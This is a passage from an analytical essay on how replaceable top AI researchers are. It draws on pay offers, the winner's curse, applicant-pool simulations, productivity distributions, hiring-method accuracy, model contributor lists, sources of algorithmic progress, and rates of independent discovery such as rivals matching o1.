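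The value of an edge also depends on the lab's budget. Anthropic spent 4.3 times as much on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same period of 2025. An advantage of 0.25% was therefore worth 4.3 times as much, even if no one had become better at research. Growing budgets could explain why offers rose so fast, so rising pay alone does not show that top researchers are pulling further ahead of the rest.

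Mark Zuckerberg has made a looser version of the argument. Siegler, a technology columnist, quotes him as saying that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should do whatever it takes to get the "50 or 70" top researchers it needs. Zuckerberg also told The Information that their pay was "still quite small" next to Meta's investment in data centres. The comparison is fair, but it mostly shows that Meta can afford the packages. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating expenses totalled $17.5 billion for the quarter. Three months of a $100 million annual package would have been about 0.14% of that, regardless of what the researcher achieved.

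For people who worry about AI progress, the example shows that paying a researcher $100 million doesn't mean research would stall without them, because the proportional gap between two candidates may be tiny. But it also shows that a tiny share of a huge effort can be large in absolute terms. If the better candidate refused the job, it would set the lab back as much as switching off $100 million worth of computers.

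If a lab's progress is proportional to the compute it uses well, that 0.25% loss over a year sets it back by about 22 hours. A company racing its competitors may be happy to pay $100 million to avoid that delay, but someone who hopes to give society more time to prepare for powerful AI might reasonably think the delay matters very little.

### Other things the money can buy

Part of a pay package may only replace shares that a recruit gives up by leaving, as in the 2025 offers that *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes. A researcher who would lose $60 million in shares gains only $40 million from a $100 million offer. The other $60 million reflects how well their old employer's shares have done, which may have little to do with the researcher.

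Labs also pay for knowledge. Ho notes that top researchers know the results of experiments that competitors haven't run and that would be very expensive to repeat. This knowledge is valuable to a rival even if the researcher has no unusual talent. But any colleague who knows the same results could supply it just as well, and the old lab still has the information after the researcher leaves. Once the new lab has learned the results, the researcher may be no harder to replace than anyone else of similar ability.

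A lab may also want to keep a researcher away from a competitor. Suppose a recruit would be worth $30 million a year more to Meta than the next-best candidate, and losing the recruit would cost OpenAI $70 million. If Meta gained a dollar for every dollar OpenAI lost, it could justify paying an extra $100 million, but only $30 million of that would reflect what the recruit does at Meta. Labs have little reason to admit this motive, so it is hard to know how common it is.

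Some of the highest offers are for managers. Bosworth said recruits for Meta's few leadership roles "do command a premium", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Ruoming Pang, for example, had led Apple's model team. Noam Brown, whom Ho cites as a superstar researcher, recently described himself as a manager at OpenAI. Good managers can be hard to replace too, and a manager who helps 50 researchers each do slightly better work has the kind of reach Rosen's theory requires. But managers' pay is poor evidence about the value of an elite researcher who works alone.

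A famous recruit can bring in others. Advisor Perspectives' *Zuckerberg’s $100 Million AI Job Offers Are Paying Off* (2025) describes a "halo effect" at Meta, where the investor Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, joined after Alexandr Wang. If Wang's arrival helped persuade them, some of what Meta paid for him was for attracting them. But they might have come anyway, since Meta was making large offers to many people at the time. The halo effect could also make the first well-known recruit much harder to replace than the tenth, even if the tenth is the better scientist.

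Competition to be first strengthens all these motives. Ho describes labs as racing to automate large amounts of human labour, a prize that might be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. If being first is worth just $1 trillion to a lab, a recruit who raises its chance of winning by 0.01 percentage points is worth $100 million. Much of this value comes at other labs' expense. If two rivals each hire someone equally good, both may end up paying more for the same chance of winning as before. Ho compares this to high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade slightly faster with almost no benefit to society.

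### When the highest bidder is wrong

Labs probably don't know what a researcher is worth, although the arithmetic so far assumes they do. Ho knows of no good way to quantify researcher quality. Tests such as RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, cover small, isolated tasks, Ho says, while real projects can involve millions of lines of code, vague goals and many people. Ho also acknowledges that labs may be poor judges of how much researcher quality matters.

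Uncertainty about a researcher's value leads labs to overpay even if their estimates are right on average. Suppose that a researcher would be worth $50 million to any of five labs, and that the labs estimate this value at $20 million, $35 million, $50 million, $65 million and $80 million. The estimates average $50 million, but the lab with the highest one wins, and it has to offer a little over $65 million to beat the next lab, so it loses about $15 million. Economists call this the winner's curse. A sensible bidder allows for it by offering less than its own estimate, but that is hard to do in a fast-moving contest.

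The winner's curse is weaker when a researcher is worth different amounts to different labs. After Llama 4's disappointing reception, Meta may have had more to gain from an experienced recruit than OpenAI had to lose. The highest bidder may therefore be the company that needs the person most, though outsiders would find it difficult to tell such a well-judged bid from a mistake.

One company's mistakes in judging talent can also raise pay elsewhere. In Gabaix and Landier's model, if a tenth of companies wanted to pay their chief executives twice as much as similar-sized competitors did, the pay of all chief executives would roughly double. If a tenth instead wanted to pay half as much, pay would fall by only 9%. Companies that judge talent well have to match the inflated offers or accept someone less able.

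These exact numbers shouldn't be applied to the AI market, which has few bidders and differs in many ways from the market for chief executives. But the mechanism fits what happened in 2025, when OpenAI raised pay after losing staff to Meta. If a researcher stayed at OpenAI and received a large bonus, it was because a competitor had become willing to pay more, not because the researcher had become harder to replace.

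### What a high bid establishes

After allowing for all the other motives, a real offer is good evidence that a lab expects a person to be worth at least that much more than an available alternative. It is better evidence than an executive's praise, because the lab has to pay if the candidate accepts. But an offer shows only the minimum a lab is willing to pay. Zuckerberg doubled a reported offer of $125 million to Matt Deitke, so the first figure was below Meta's limit. The point at which other bidders drop out gives a rough maximum, but only for what the person is worth to them, with their own budgets and staff.

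Even a perfectly judged offer doesn't show how replaceable a researcher is, because pay reflects how much more value they add than the next-best candidate, while replaceability is the share of their value that candidate could provide. For example, two researchers could each justify an extra $100 million a year. The first adds $2 billion of value to a lab, and the next-best candidate would add $1.9 billion, so the first is 95% replaceable. The second adds $100 million by doing something nobody else could do, so they are 0% replaceable. The lab would bid the same amount for both, so telling them apart requires knowing how much the next-best candidate would achieve.

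Modest pay is also weak evidence that someone is easy to replace. An employer usually has to pay only enough to beat a worker's other options. Someone who knows one lab's systems better than anyone else might be worth $100 million a year there and $5 million anywhere else, and could end up earning little more than $5 million. A researcher who makes it clear that no amount of money would persuade them to leave could also earn far less than they are worth to their lab, because the lab might never face a rival bid. Outsiders would then have no reason to suspect how much the lab depends on them.

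## How much better is the person hired than the next candidate?

When a lab's first choice declines, the lab loses the difference between that person's work and the runner-up's, which is C − N in the formula for true impact. High pay can reflect a very small difference, so estimating the difference requires evidence other than pay.

Employers with a thousand applicants for a job often say that losing their first choice would be a serious setback, even though it seems that one of the other applicants must be almost as good.

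### What happens as more people apply

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) uses a spreadsheet simulation to show how either side could be right. It works like this:

1. Draw a random number for each applicant to represent how productive they would be in the job.
2. Record the gap between the best applicant and the second best.
3. Repeat with pools of different sizes.
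4. Do the same again with productivity spread more unequally.

The first version draws from a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes people's heights. The gap between the top two shrinks quickly as the pool grows and levels off at around 0.3 standard deviations. For the heights of American men, that is a little under an inch.

The second version turns each number x into e^x, which gives a heavy-tailed distribution called a log-normal, in which a few people are many times more productive than the typical person. In this version, the gap between the top two applicants grows as more people apply. A larger pool contains more people who might rival the best applicant, but it is also more likely to contain someone extraordinary, and the second effect is larger.

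The gap between the person hired and the next candidate depends on how unequal people's output is. If output follows a log-normal distribution, the parameter σ (sigma) sets how unequal it is. Moving up one standard deviation multiplies a person's output by e^σ, about 1.5 when σ is 0.4 and 2.7 when σ is 1. 80,000 Hours found that as more people apply, the gap shrinks if σ is below 0.4, stays the same at 0.4, and grows if σ is higher.

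At σ = 1, the typical gap between the top two applicants is 3.7 times the median applicant's output in a pool of 100 and 6.4 times in a pool of 1,000. But the best applicant is also much better in the larger pool, so the share of their work that the runner-up could do rises from about 70% to 75%. 80,000 Hours concludes that under high inequality, more competition makes the top candidate less replaceable, which is true of the absolute loss but not of the share.

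### Ten jobs and 1,000 applicants

Labs often hire several people for similar jobs at once. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for ten identical jobs, that their ability follows a normal distribution, and that the lab can measure it perfectly. On average, the applicants who matter most will be this far above the mean:

| Rank | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.24 |
| 2 | 2.95 |
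| 10 | 2.34 |
| 11 | 2.30 |

If any of the ten declines, the eleventh-ranked applicant gets the job. That applicant is about 0.94 standard deviations worse than the top applicant, but only about 0.04 worse than the tenth. Most people with an offer don't know their rank, so for them the best estimate is the average over all ten, 0.34.

The top applicant stands out more if productivity follows a log-normal distribution. At σ = 1, the top applicant is about 25.5 times as productive as the median applicant, the tenth 10.4 times and the eleventh 10 times. The eleventh could therefore do 39% of the top applicant's work but 96% of the tenth's. At σ = 0.4, the eleventh could do 69% of the top applicant's work and 99% of the tenth's.

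This explains an objection 80,000 Hours heard from an organisation that was hiring ten people at once. The organisation said it had many similarly good candidates and found it hard to choose between them. In the log-normal simulation, the difference between the tenth and eleventh applicants was a twentieth of the difference between the top two. An employer could therefore find its last few choices almost arbitrary and still lose a lot if it couldn't hire its first choice.

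### How unequal are people at complex work?

*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) is the largest study in favour of heavy tails. It checked whether each of 198 datasets, covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, looked more like a normal distribution or a power law, which has an even heavier tail than a log-normal.

"The Best and the Rest" counted the papers that 490,185 researchers published in the top five journals of each of 54 fields between 2000 and 2009. A power law fitted the counts better than a normal distribution in every field, including computer science and robotics. In agriculture, a normal distribution would predict about 35 people with ten or more papers, but there were 460.

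These results are weaker evidence about ability than they look. The study included only researchers with at least one paper in a top journal. In computer science the average was 1.45 papers, so most researchers had only one, and a symmetrical bell curve could not have fitted. The data also cover only journals, while machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Rejecting the normal distribution doesn't establish a power law either. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) says that power laws are notoriously hard to tell from log-normal distributions, and that the log-normal usually seems to fit better.

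How much performance seems to vary also depends on how it is measured. O'Boyle and Aguinis found a long tail in the career points of professional basketball players, but a career total also reflects how long someone played and how often the coach picked them. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a research review by Daniel and Todd, reports that Beck and colleagues (2014) found no heavy tail when they looked at points per minute on court.

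Managers' ratings of their staff usually look like a bell curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis excluded such ratings because many companies instruct managers to grade on a curve, which produces a normal distribution however performance is actually distributed. Chambers (2016) also found that managers' ratings fit a normal distribution but objective measures of performance did not.

It is more useful to ask how heavy the tail is than whether there is one. Daniel and Todd report that the top 1% of people in moderately complex jobs, such as cooks, produce 3.7% of the output. The top 1% of scientists with long careers write 4% of the papers and receive about 7% of the citations, while the top 1% of companies from the start-up programme Y Combinator account for more than 80% of the total value. By this measure, scientists are much closer to cooks than to start-ups.

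Past success also includes luck, which an employer can't hire. The best evidence on this comes from a study of 2,887 physicists by Sinatra and colleagues (2016), which Daniel and Todd examine at length. Sinatra and colleagues model the citations of each paper as the product of two numbers:

Citations = Q × p

Here Q is an ability factor that stays the same throughout a scientist's career, and p is luck, which varies from paper to paper. Luck explains most of the difference between two papers, but it averages out over a career, so Q explains much more of the difference between careers.

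Q, the personal factor, varies less than total citations do. A physicist at the 99th percentile has a Q 2.9 times the median, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.46. For career citations, the 99th percentile is 7.5 times the median, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.87. Q's σ is only slightly above 0.4, the value at which the simulated gap stops shrinking.

Both figures reflect more than talent. A famous university or a fashionable topic could raise someone's Q for decades, and total citations also depend on how many papers a person writes. But together the two figures give a more realistic range for researchers than σ = 1 does.

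### How much of the difference can an employer see?

A lab judges ability from a CV, test scores and interviews, so its ranking will contain mistakes. The gaps between candidates shrank when 80,000 Hours added random errors to the employer's judgement, typically making its estimate of a person's productivity between 0.4 and 2.2 times the true value.

Psychologists measure the accuracy of a hiring method by its correlation with later job performance, where 0 means that the method is useless and 1 means that it is perfect. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, argue that earlier reviews had overcorrected for a statistical problem and made many methods look too good. Their revised averages are:

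| Method | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work | 0.33 |
| Test of cognitive ability | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 |

Combining methods improves prediction. Across all combinations of up to five common methods, the average correlation between scores and performance was 0.47. If both follow normal distributions, a candidate who scores 3 standard deviations above average is expected to perform only 0.47 × 3 = 1.4 standard deviations above average. The expected gaps between candidates shrink in the same proportion, so losing the top applicant in the example lowers expected performance by 0.44 standard deviations instead of 0.94.

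The next table applies this to three possible distributions. Each figure is the share of a hire's work that the eleventh-ranked applicant could do. The normal distribution uses a standard deviation of 47.5% of average output, which Daniel and Todd report for highly complex jobs such as physician. The original data for those jobs did not look normal, so this row probably makes the top applicant seem too easy to replace.

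| Distribution of performance | Top applicant, perfect assessment | Top applicant, accuracy of 0.47 | Average of the ten hires, accuracy of 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, complex jobs | 82% | 88% | 95% |
| Log-normal, σ = 0.46 (physicists' Q) | 65% | 82% | 93% |
| Log-normal, σ = 0.87 (physicists' career citations) | 44% | 68% | 86% |

Someone who receives one of ten offers from a large pool should therefore expect to be roughly 86% to 95% replaceable within the lab, even if performance is quite heavy-tailed. These figures apply only if the lab fills the job, and they don't include what the eleventh applicant would have done elsewhere.

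The 0.47 is an average over many occupations, and accuracy varies a lot between workplaces. A frontier lab may do better with tests designed for its own work. But hiring methods are less accurate among people who are already similar, and applicants who reach a lab's final round have all passed several filters.

The candidate with the highest score probably had some good luck on the day, so the true gap between that candidate and the runner-up is likely to be smaller than the measured one. The employer seldom finds out, because it never sees the runner-up do the job.

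### Employers' own estimates

In *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, Moss and Sleegers (2025) surveyed 25 people at a meeting for leaders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The survey asked how much money their organisation would need to receive to make up for hiring its second choice instead of its first, and how much to make up for leaving the job empty.

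| Average answer | Junior job | Senior job |
|---|---|---|
| First choice over second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| First choice over leaving the job empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

Dividing the first row by the second suggests that these employers would lose about a third of the hire's value if they had to take the runner-up instead, for both junior and senior jobs. The simulation gives a smaller gap between the top two applicants at realistic levels of inequality. Even with perfect assessment and a σ of 0.87, the second-best of 1,000 applicants could do about 78% of the best one's work, or 22% less.

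The employers may be right, since their applicant pools are often small and they look for unusual combinations of skills and values. But they have worked with the person they hired and only interviewed the runner-up. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, some found these questions confusing, and answers to a single question typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Moss and Sleegers caution that the averages can be far above the typical answer.

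The dollar figures are weak evidence about frontier labs, because the organizations surveyed are mostly small non-profits that depend on donations, and the skills respondents valued most included leadership, management and government expertise. The ratio of one third might apply better to labs, but no comparable survey of labs exists to check it.

Runners-up can be good enough to be worth hiring elsewhere. *More sharing of top candidates*, a memo for the 2025 meeting of the same forum, urges organisations to share the names of finalists who impressed them but did not get the job.

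### How many people apply to frontier labs?

The number of applicants per job would help show which part of the simulation applies, but labs publish very little about it. Anthropic releases no official acceptance rates, according to *How hard is Anthropic interview*, a post on the recruiter Leon Staff's blog. The post's estimate of under 1% for machine learning researchers is pieced together from candidates' reports and similar sources, so it deserves little weight.

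The best first-hand numbers concern performance engineers, who make software run faster on AI chips. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a test that Anthropic has used for this job since early 2024. Candidates had four hours, later two, to speed up a program on a simulated chip. More than 1,000 people completed it, and dozens of them now work at the company. That implies Anthropic hired between 2% and 10% of the people who finished the test, and a smaller share of everyone who applied.

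In the first batch of candidates to take the test, one scored far higher than the rest. Soon after joining, he worked around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. This is consistent with a heavy-tailed distribution, but it is a single case, chosen by the test's designer. The rejected candidates had no chance to show what they could have done in the job.

Hume also reports that several of Anthropic's best performance engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, which is consistent with years of experience being a poor predictor of performance. But such recruits are rare. BestHub's *What Types of Engineers Anthropic Hires*, which summarises 1,680 résumés, reports a median of 12.2 years of earlier work and only 50 engineers with less than three. If labs overlook strong people with little experience, the best available substitute may be better than the one they would choose.

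A good test can stop working as AI models improve. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, matched the best human result within the two-hour limit. Since candidates were allowed to use AI, scores no longer separated the strongest candidates from the model, and Hume had to design a more unusual set of puzzles.

Labs also select for things other than technical skill. Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. A candidate who fails that interview could be a better engineer than the one who passes. If the first choice declines, the replacement might therefore do more capabilities work than the first choice would have.

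When a company hires faster than its pool of good applicants grows, it takes the best ones first, and the top applicants who remain differ less from one another. According to BestHub, 686 engineers joined Anthropic in 2025 and another 455 joined by June 2026. Most of them should probably be compared with someone just below the hiring bar, as the tenth applicant was in the example.

### Researchers whom labs approach by name

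The applicant-pool model fits graduates and ordinary engineers much better than it fits elite researchers, most of whom never apply. 80,000 Hours notes that the best candidates often need strong encouragement, because they are busy with other projects or underestimate themselves, and that very talented people rarely apply for jobs below their level. A lab that wants such a person has to identify and contact candidates itself.

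Few candidates may be qualified. If only 20 people have the experience to direct a certain kind of training run, and their ability follows a normal distribution, the best is on average about 0.46 standard deviations better than the second best, compared with 0.29 in a pool of 1,000.

The second person on the list may not be available either. If each person has a one in four chance of accepting, the lab will need to make four more offers on average after its first choice declines, reaching about the fifth name. The gap between the first and the fifth of 20 people is 1.1 standard deviations. With the physicists' range for σ, the fifth person could do roughly 40% to 60% of the first choice's work. Meta was in this situation in 2025 if Sam Altman was right that it had to go far down its list.

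A lab may also judge well-known researchers more accurately than applicants, because it can study years of their work and ask former colleagues about them. Daniel and Todd say that a scientist's ability factor can be estimated from citations about 15 years into a career. Some of the most expensive AI recruits, such as the 24-year-old Matt Deitke, have far shorter records, so labs have much less evidence to judge them by.

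It is unclear whether people on such a list differ more or less than people in general. They have all passed the same demanding filters, which should make them more alike. But Daniel and Todd find that tails tend to be heavier in more elite groups, perhaps because early success brings better colleagues and resources, which lead to more success. They don't know how general this pattern is.

Researchers on the list also aren't equally hard to replace. If ability were normally distributed and a lab with perfect information could recruit the best 50 of 1,000 researchers, the best would be about 1.6 standard deviations better than the 51st, who would be the replacement, while the 50th would be only about 0.01 better.

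## Do a few researchers make most of the important contributions?

A lab ranks candidates because it cares about what they will discover. Many of the best-known advances in AI are each credited to only a handful of people, so a few researchers seem to make most of the progress, though others might have made the same discoveries without them.

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, according to an essay by Brian Potter quoted in (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025). Bell got most of the credit, but if he had never worked on the problem, the world would probably have had telephones at about the same time.

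Credit for AI research may be just as misleading. Someone deciding whether to join a lab needs to know how much later its discoveries would come if they didn't join. They can't learn this from a list of who made which discoveries.

### Citations and contributor lists

Credit is concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) found that about 20% of papers using AI, across many sciences and not just machine learning, receive 80% of the citations. *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (Frahm and Shepelyansky, 2026) used Google Scholar to compare scientists within leading universities such as Princeton and Cambridge. The most-cited tenth accounted for about 65% of their university's citations, and the least-cited half accounted for 3%.

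These figures probably exaggerate how much the scientists differ, since a professor has had decades longer to collect citations than someone who has just finished a doctorate. Citations also leave out people who nearly made the same discovery. Michaël Bikard, who studies simultaneous discoveries, explains in INSEAD Knowledge that several teams can share credit for a discovery, and that journals sometimes print their papers side by side. But a researcher who was six months from the same result, and gave up after seeing it published, gets no citations for it.

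Even a very successful scientist's record is uneven. Frahm and Shepelyansky found that for world-leading scientists, the top 1% of articles receive 30% of the citations on average. A lab that hires someone for one famous paper can't count on another from them.

Researchers publish much less after they move to companies, so the credits in technical reports are often the best public evidence of who built a frontier model. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, lists about 200 people, 18 of them as core contributors. OpenAI's credits for o1, the model DeepSeek set out to match with R1, list 21 "foundational contributors" before much longer lists of other staff. About 20 people therefore seem to have done the central work on each model.

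But the labels don't necessarily measure importance. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 defines a core contributor as someone who worked on the model for at least two-thirds of the project. That definition is based on time, so it would exclude a researcher who supplied the decisive idea in a month and moved on. Meta and DeepSeek both list names alphabetically, which hides any differences within a group. The lists also leave out people at other organisations whose published ideas the model depends on. And a lab that fears losing staff has good reason not to tell competitors who mattered most.

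### Which innovations made training more efficient?

Another approach is to identify the ideas that mattered first, and then who had them. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power a new method needs to match an old one. A method that gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power is a 10× gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of the overall rate of progress, ranging from about 3× to 4× a year.

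Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where gains in algorithmic efficiency came from between 2012 and 2023. They started with a small modern Transformer and swapped its components for older versions one at a time. After each swap, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

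They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending this trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives the following breakdown:

| Innovation | Gain in efficiency | Number of doublings | Share of doublings |
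|---|---|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Balancing model size and training data better | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
| All of these together | About 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

The gains multiply, so the shares are measured in doublings. The second row refers to a 2022 DeepMind paper, usually called Chinchilla after the model it introduced. The paper showed that labs following OpenAI's earlier advice were making their models too large and training them on too little data.

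*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had earlier estimated the Transformer's advantage at only about 7×, or 20% of the total gains over nine years. Much of the difference is probably due to scale, since the 352× figure holds only if the advantage keeps growing far beyond the sizes that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of their argument. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation heroic, because it spans about five orders of magnitude of compute. But when Gundlach and colleagues tested their conclusion by changing the difference between the two growth trends by 25% in either direction, the Transformer and Chinchilla still accounted for most of the gains.

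They didn't test the effect of better training data, which Epoch AI thinks could explain a large part of the progress. One way to improve data is to train a model on a stronger model's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% as much training compute. Labs and their suppliers employ many people to produce and filter data. If data mattered more than new designs, progress would therefore depend less on a few inventors.

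The earlier estimate of the total gain is about 22,000×, 6.5 times more than Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Even if all of the missing gain came from better data and small improvements, the Transformer and Chinchilla would still account for about 72% of the doublings. So a few ideas probably produced most of the gains up to 2023, unless the extrapolation is badly wrong.

The Transformer paper has eight authors and the Chinchilla paper has 22, a tiny share of the people working in AI at the time. But these researchers deserve only part of the credit for the gain. Switching to Transformers was worth about 77× at 2017 levels of compute, and this grew to 352× because labs built and paid for much larger computers.

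### How much progress comes from compute alone?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked at 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to divide the differences in the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, among four causes:

- how much compute the developer used to train the model
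- when the model came out, which captures techniques that the whole field shared
- which company made it, which captures that company's own techniques
- anything else that was particular to the model.

Training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. The compute used to train the best models grew almost 5,000-fold, while techniques shared across companies made training only 7.5 times more efficient. Across all 809 models studied, companies' own techniques explained 14–18% of the differences in performance.

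If everything that one company knows and its rivals don't makes only a modest difference at the frontier, one researcher's share of that difference must be smaller still. But the regression can't measure what the Transformer contributed, because nearly all of these models are Transformers. Some of the progress that Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute was possible only because somebody had invented a network that makes good use of it.

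Models from the same company also differ greatly in how efficiently they turn compute into performance. After the regression accounted for the company and the release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times more efficient than one at the 10th. Good judgement by a few researchers could explain some of that gap. So could luck, or companies designing some models for narrow purposes and not caring much about their scores on a general test.

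### The Transformer

An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a kind of memory as it goes. It is slow to train because each step has to wait for the previous one, and it tends to lose information about words that came much earlier.

In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added a mechanism called attention to a translation system. Before producing each word, the system weighted every word in the original sentence, giving the most weight to those it scored as most relevant. Other researchers soon developed variants, including some that applied attention within a single sentence, which became known as self-attention. In May 2017, a month before the Transformer paper, a team at Facebook published a fast translation system that kept attention but no longer processed words one at a time.

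The Transformer went further and relied almost entirely on self-attention to relate words to one another. For each word, it calculates how relevant every other word is and combines their information accordingly. During training it can do this for all words at once, which suits modern chips well.

"Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, credits its eight authors equally and lists them in random order, but it also explains who did what. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first Transformers. Noam Shazeer proposed the paper's method of calculating attention and the use of several attention calculations in parallel. Niki Parmar tested many variants, Llion Jones wrote the initial code, and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez built software that greatly sped up the research.

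Citations of "Attention Is All You Need" give all eight authors the same credit, but the effect of losing one would have depended on who it was. Without Uszkoreit, the project might not have started when it did. Without one of the engineers, it would probably have gone ahead more slowly. Without Shazeer, the team might have published a weaker model that someone else improved a few months later. Nobody can say which of these losses would have been worst, but each would probably have mattered less than losing the whole team.

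The related work suggests that the field would have found the Transformer before long without any of its inventors. Attention was already popular, and Facebook's system shows that a rival was also trying to remove the slow step. Gwern's *You Could've Invented Transformers* proposes a tutorial that would derive the design logically from very simple language models. If someone can write it, that would be some evidence that the Transformer was within reach, although any invention looks more obvious afterwards.

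On the other hand, researchers had most of the Transformer's parts by 2015 and took about two more years to put them together. Without Transformers, labs might also have been disappointed by the returns from larger LSTMs and stopped funding them, leaving fewer people looking for something better. But that could just as easily have encouraged people to search for alternatives.

A delay of several months to two years seems plausible, but this is a guess based on how close other teams were. The 2024 estimate that the Transformer was worth nearly two years of algorithmic progress measures how useful the invention was, not how soon someone else would have made it.

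### How often do people make the same discovery?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 examples. He also pointed out that people had been independently noticing this pattern since at least the early 19th century.

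Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objects that such lists show only that simultaneous discovery is possible. To know how common it is, one also has to count the discoveries that only one person made. Studies that try to do this find much lower rates:

| Evidence | Share with another discoverer at about the same time |
|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 scientists in 1966 | About 2.5% of projects |
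| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| Disputes over who invented something first, US patents, 1998–2014 | At most 0.02% of patents |

Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long a discovery would be delayed if the original discoverer gave up. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of making the discovery each year, the chance that nobody makes it within 20 years is 54–67%. This would make most discoverers very hard to replace.

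But important ideas attract more people. In the protein data, the structures that several teams worked out independently averaged 26 citations within five years, compared with 17 for the others. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If an important discovery has a 10% chance of being made each year, the chance of waiting more than 20 years for it falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that there are probably backups for most ideas that look important in advance, but not for the details or for ideas whose importance becomes clear only later.

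Mathematics during the Cold War provides an example of an idea that nobody nearby could supply. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact with the Soviet Union became easier, he learned that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such problems.

The problems frontier labs work on are more like the popular proteins than Diaconis's problem. The labs all want cheaper training, better reasoning and more reliable agents, and they pay thousands of skilled people to look for ways to achieve them. Most of their important discoveries should therefore be ones that several people could have made.

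Ideas that work well only at large scale may be an exception. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an idea can look unimpressive in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse. Only a few companies can afford to test it properly, and someone there has to believe in it enough to fund the test. If elite researchers are especially good at recognising these ideas, they could be much harder to replace than the number of people in the field suggests.

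### How quickly did rivals match o1?

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek previewed its own in November and released R1 in January 2025. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and DeepSeek reported 79.2% for o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative. The newsletter also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks.

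Competitors needed only weeks or months to do what o1's inventors had done, but they already knew the most important fact, which was that the method worked. Their speed therefore doesn't show that the inventors were highly replaceable. OpenAI had said that o1 learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success, and that o1 kept improving with more training and more time to think. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning and didn't publish instructions for reproducing it, but a rival could now spend heavily on the approach without worrying that it couldn't work.

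Some of the work was still difficult. DeepSeek reported that it had tried two other popular approaches without success. One scored each step of the model's reasoning, and the other searched through many possible next steps. Hints aren't always enough to match the original system, either. After DeepMind revealed AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team took seven months to build a similar system from only a rough description of the design. Theirs scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

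How replaceable o1's inventors were depends on when other labs would have developed a reasoning model if OpenAI had never announced one. DeepSeek's earlier work is better evidence about this than R1 is. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, along with experiments applying it to mathematics. DeepSeek was therefore already working in the right direction and might have reached something like R1 on its own. But it could have taken a year or more longer, because it would have had less reason to put so much effort into one method.

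The length of OpenAI's lead is also uncertain. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it. If OpenAI had the method six months before the announcement, for example, its lead over R1 was ten months rather than four.

Fast copying can increase a discoverer's effect on the field. If OpenAI's announcement led five other labs to develop reasoning models a year early, the researchers behind o1 sped up six companies, whereas they would have sped up only OpenAI if no one could have copied the method. The speed with which rivals caught up should therefore not reassure someone who worries about faster AI progress.

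### Measuring the delay

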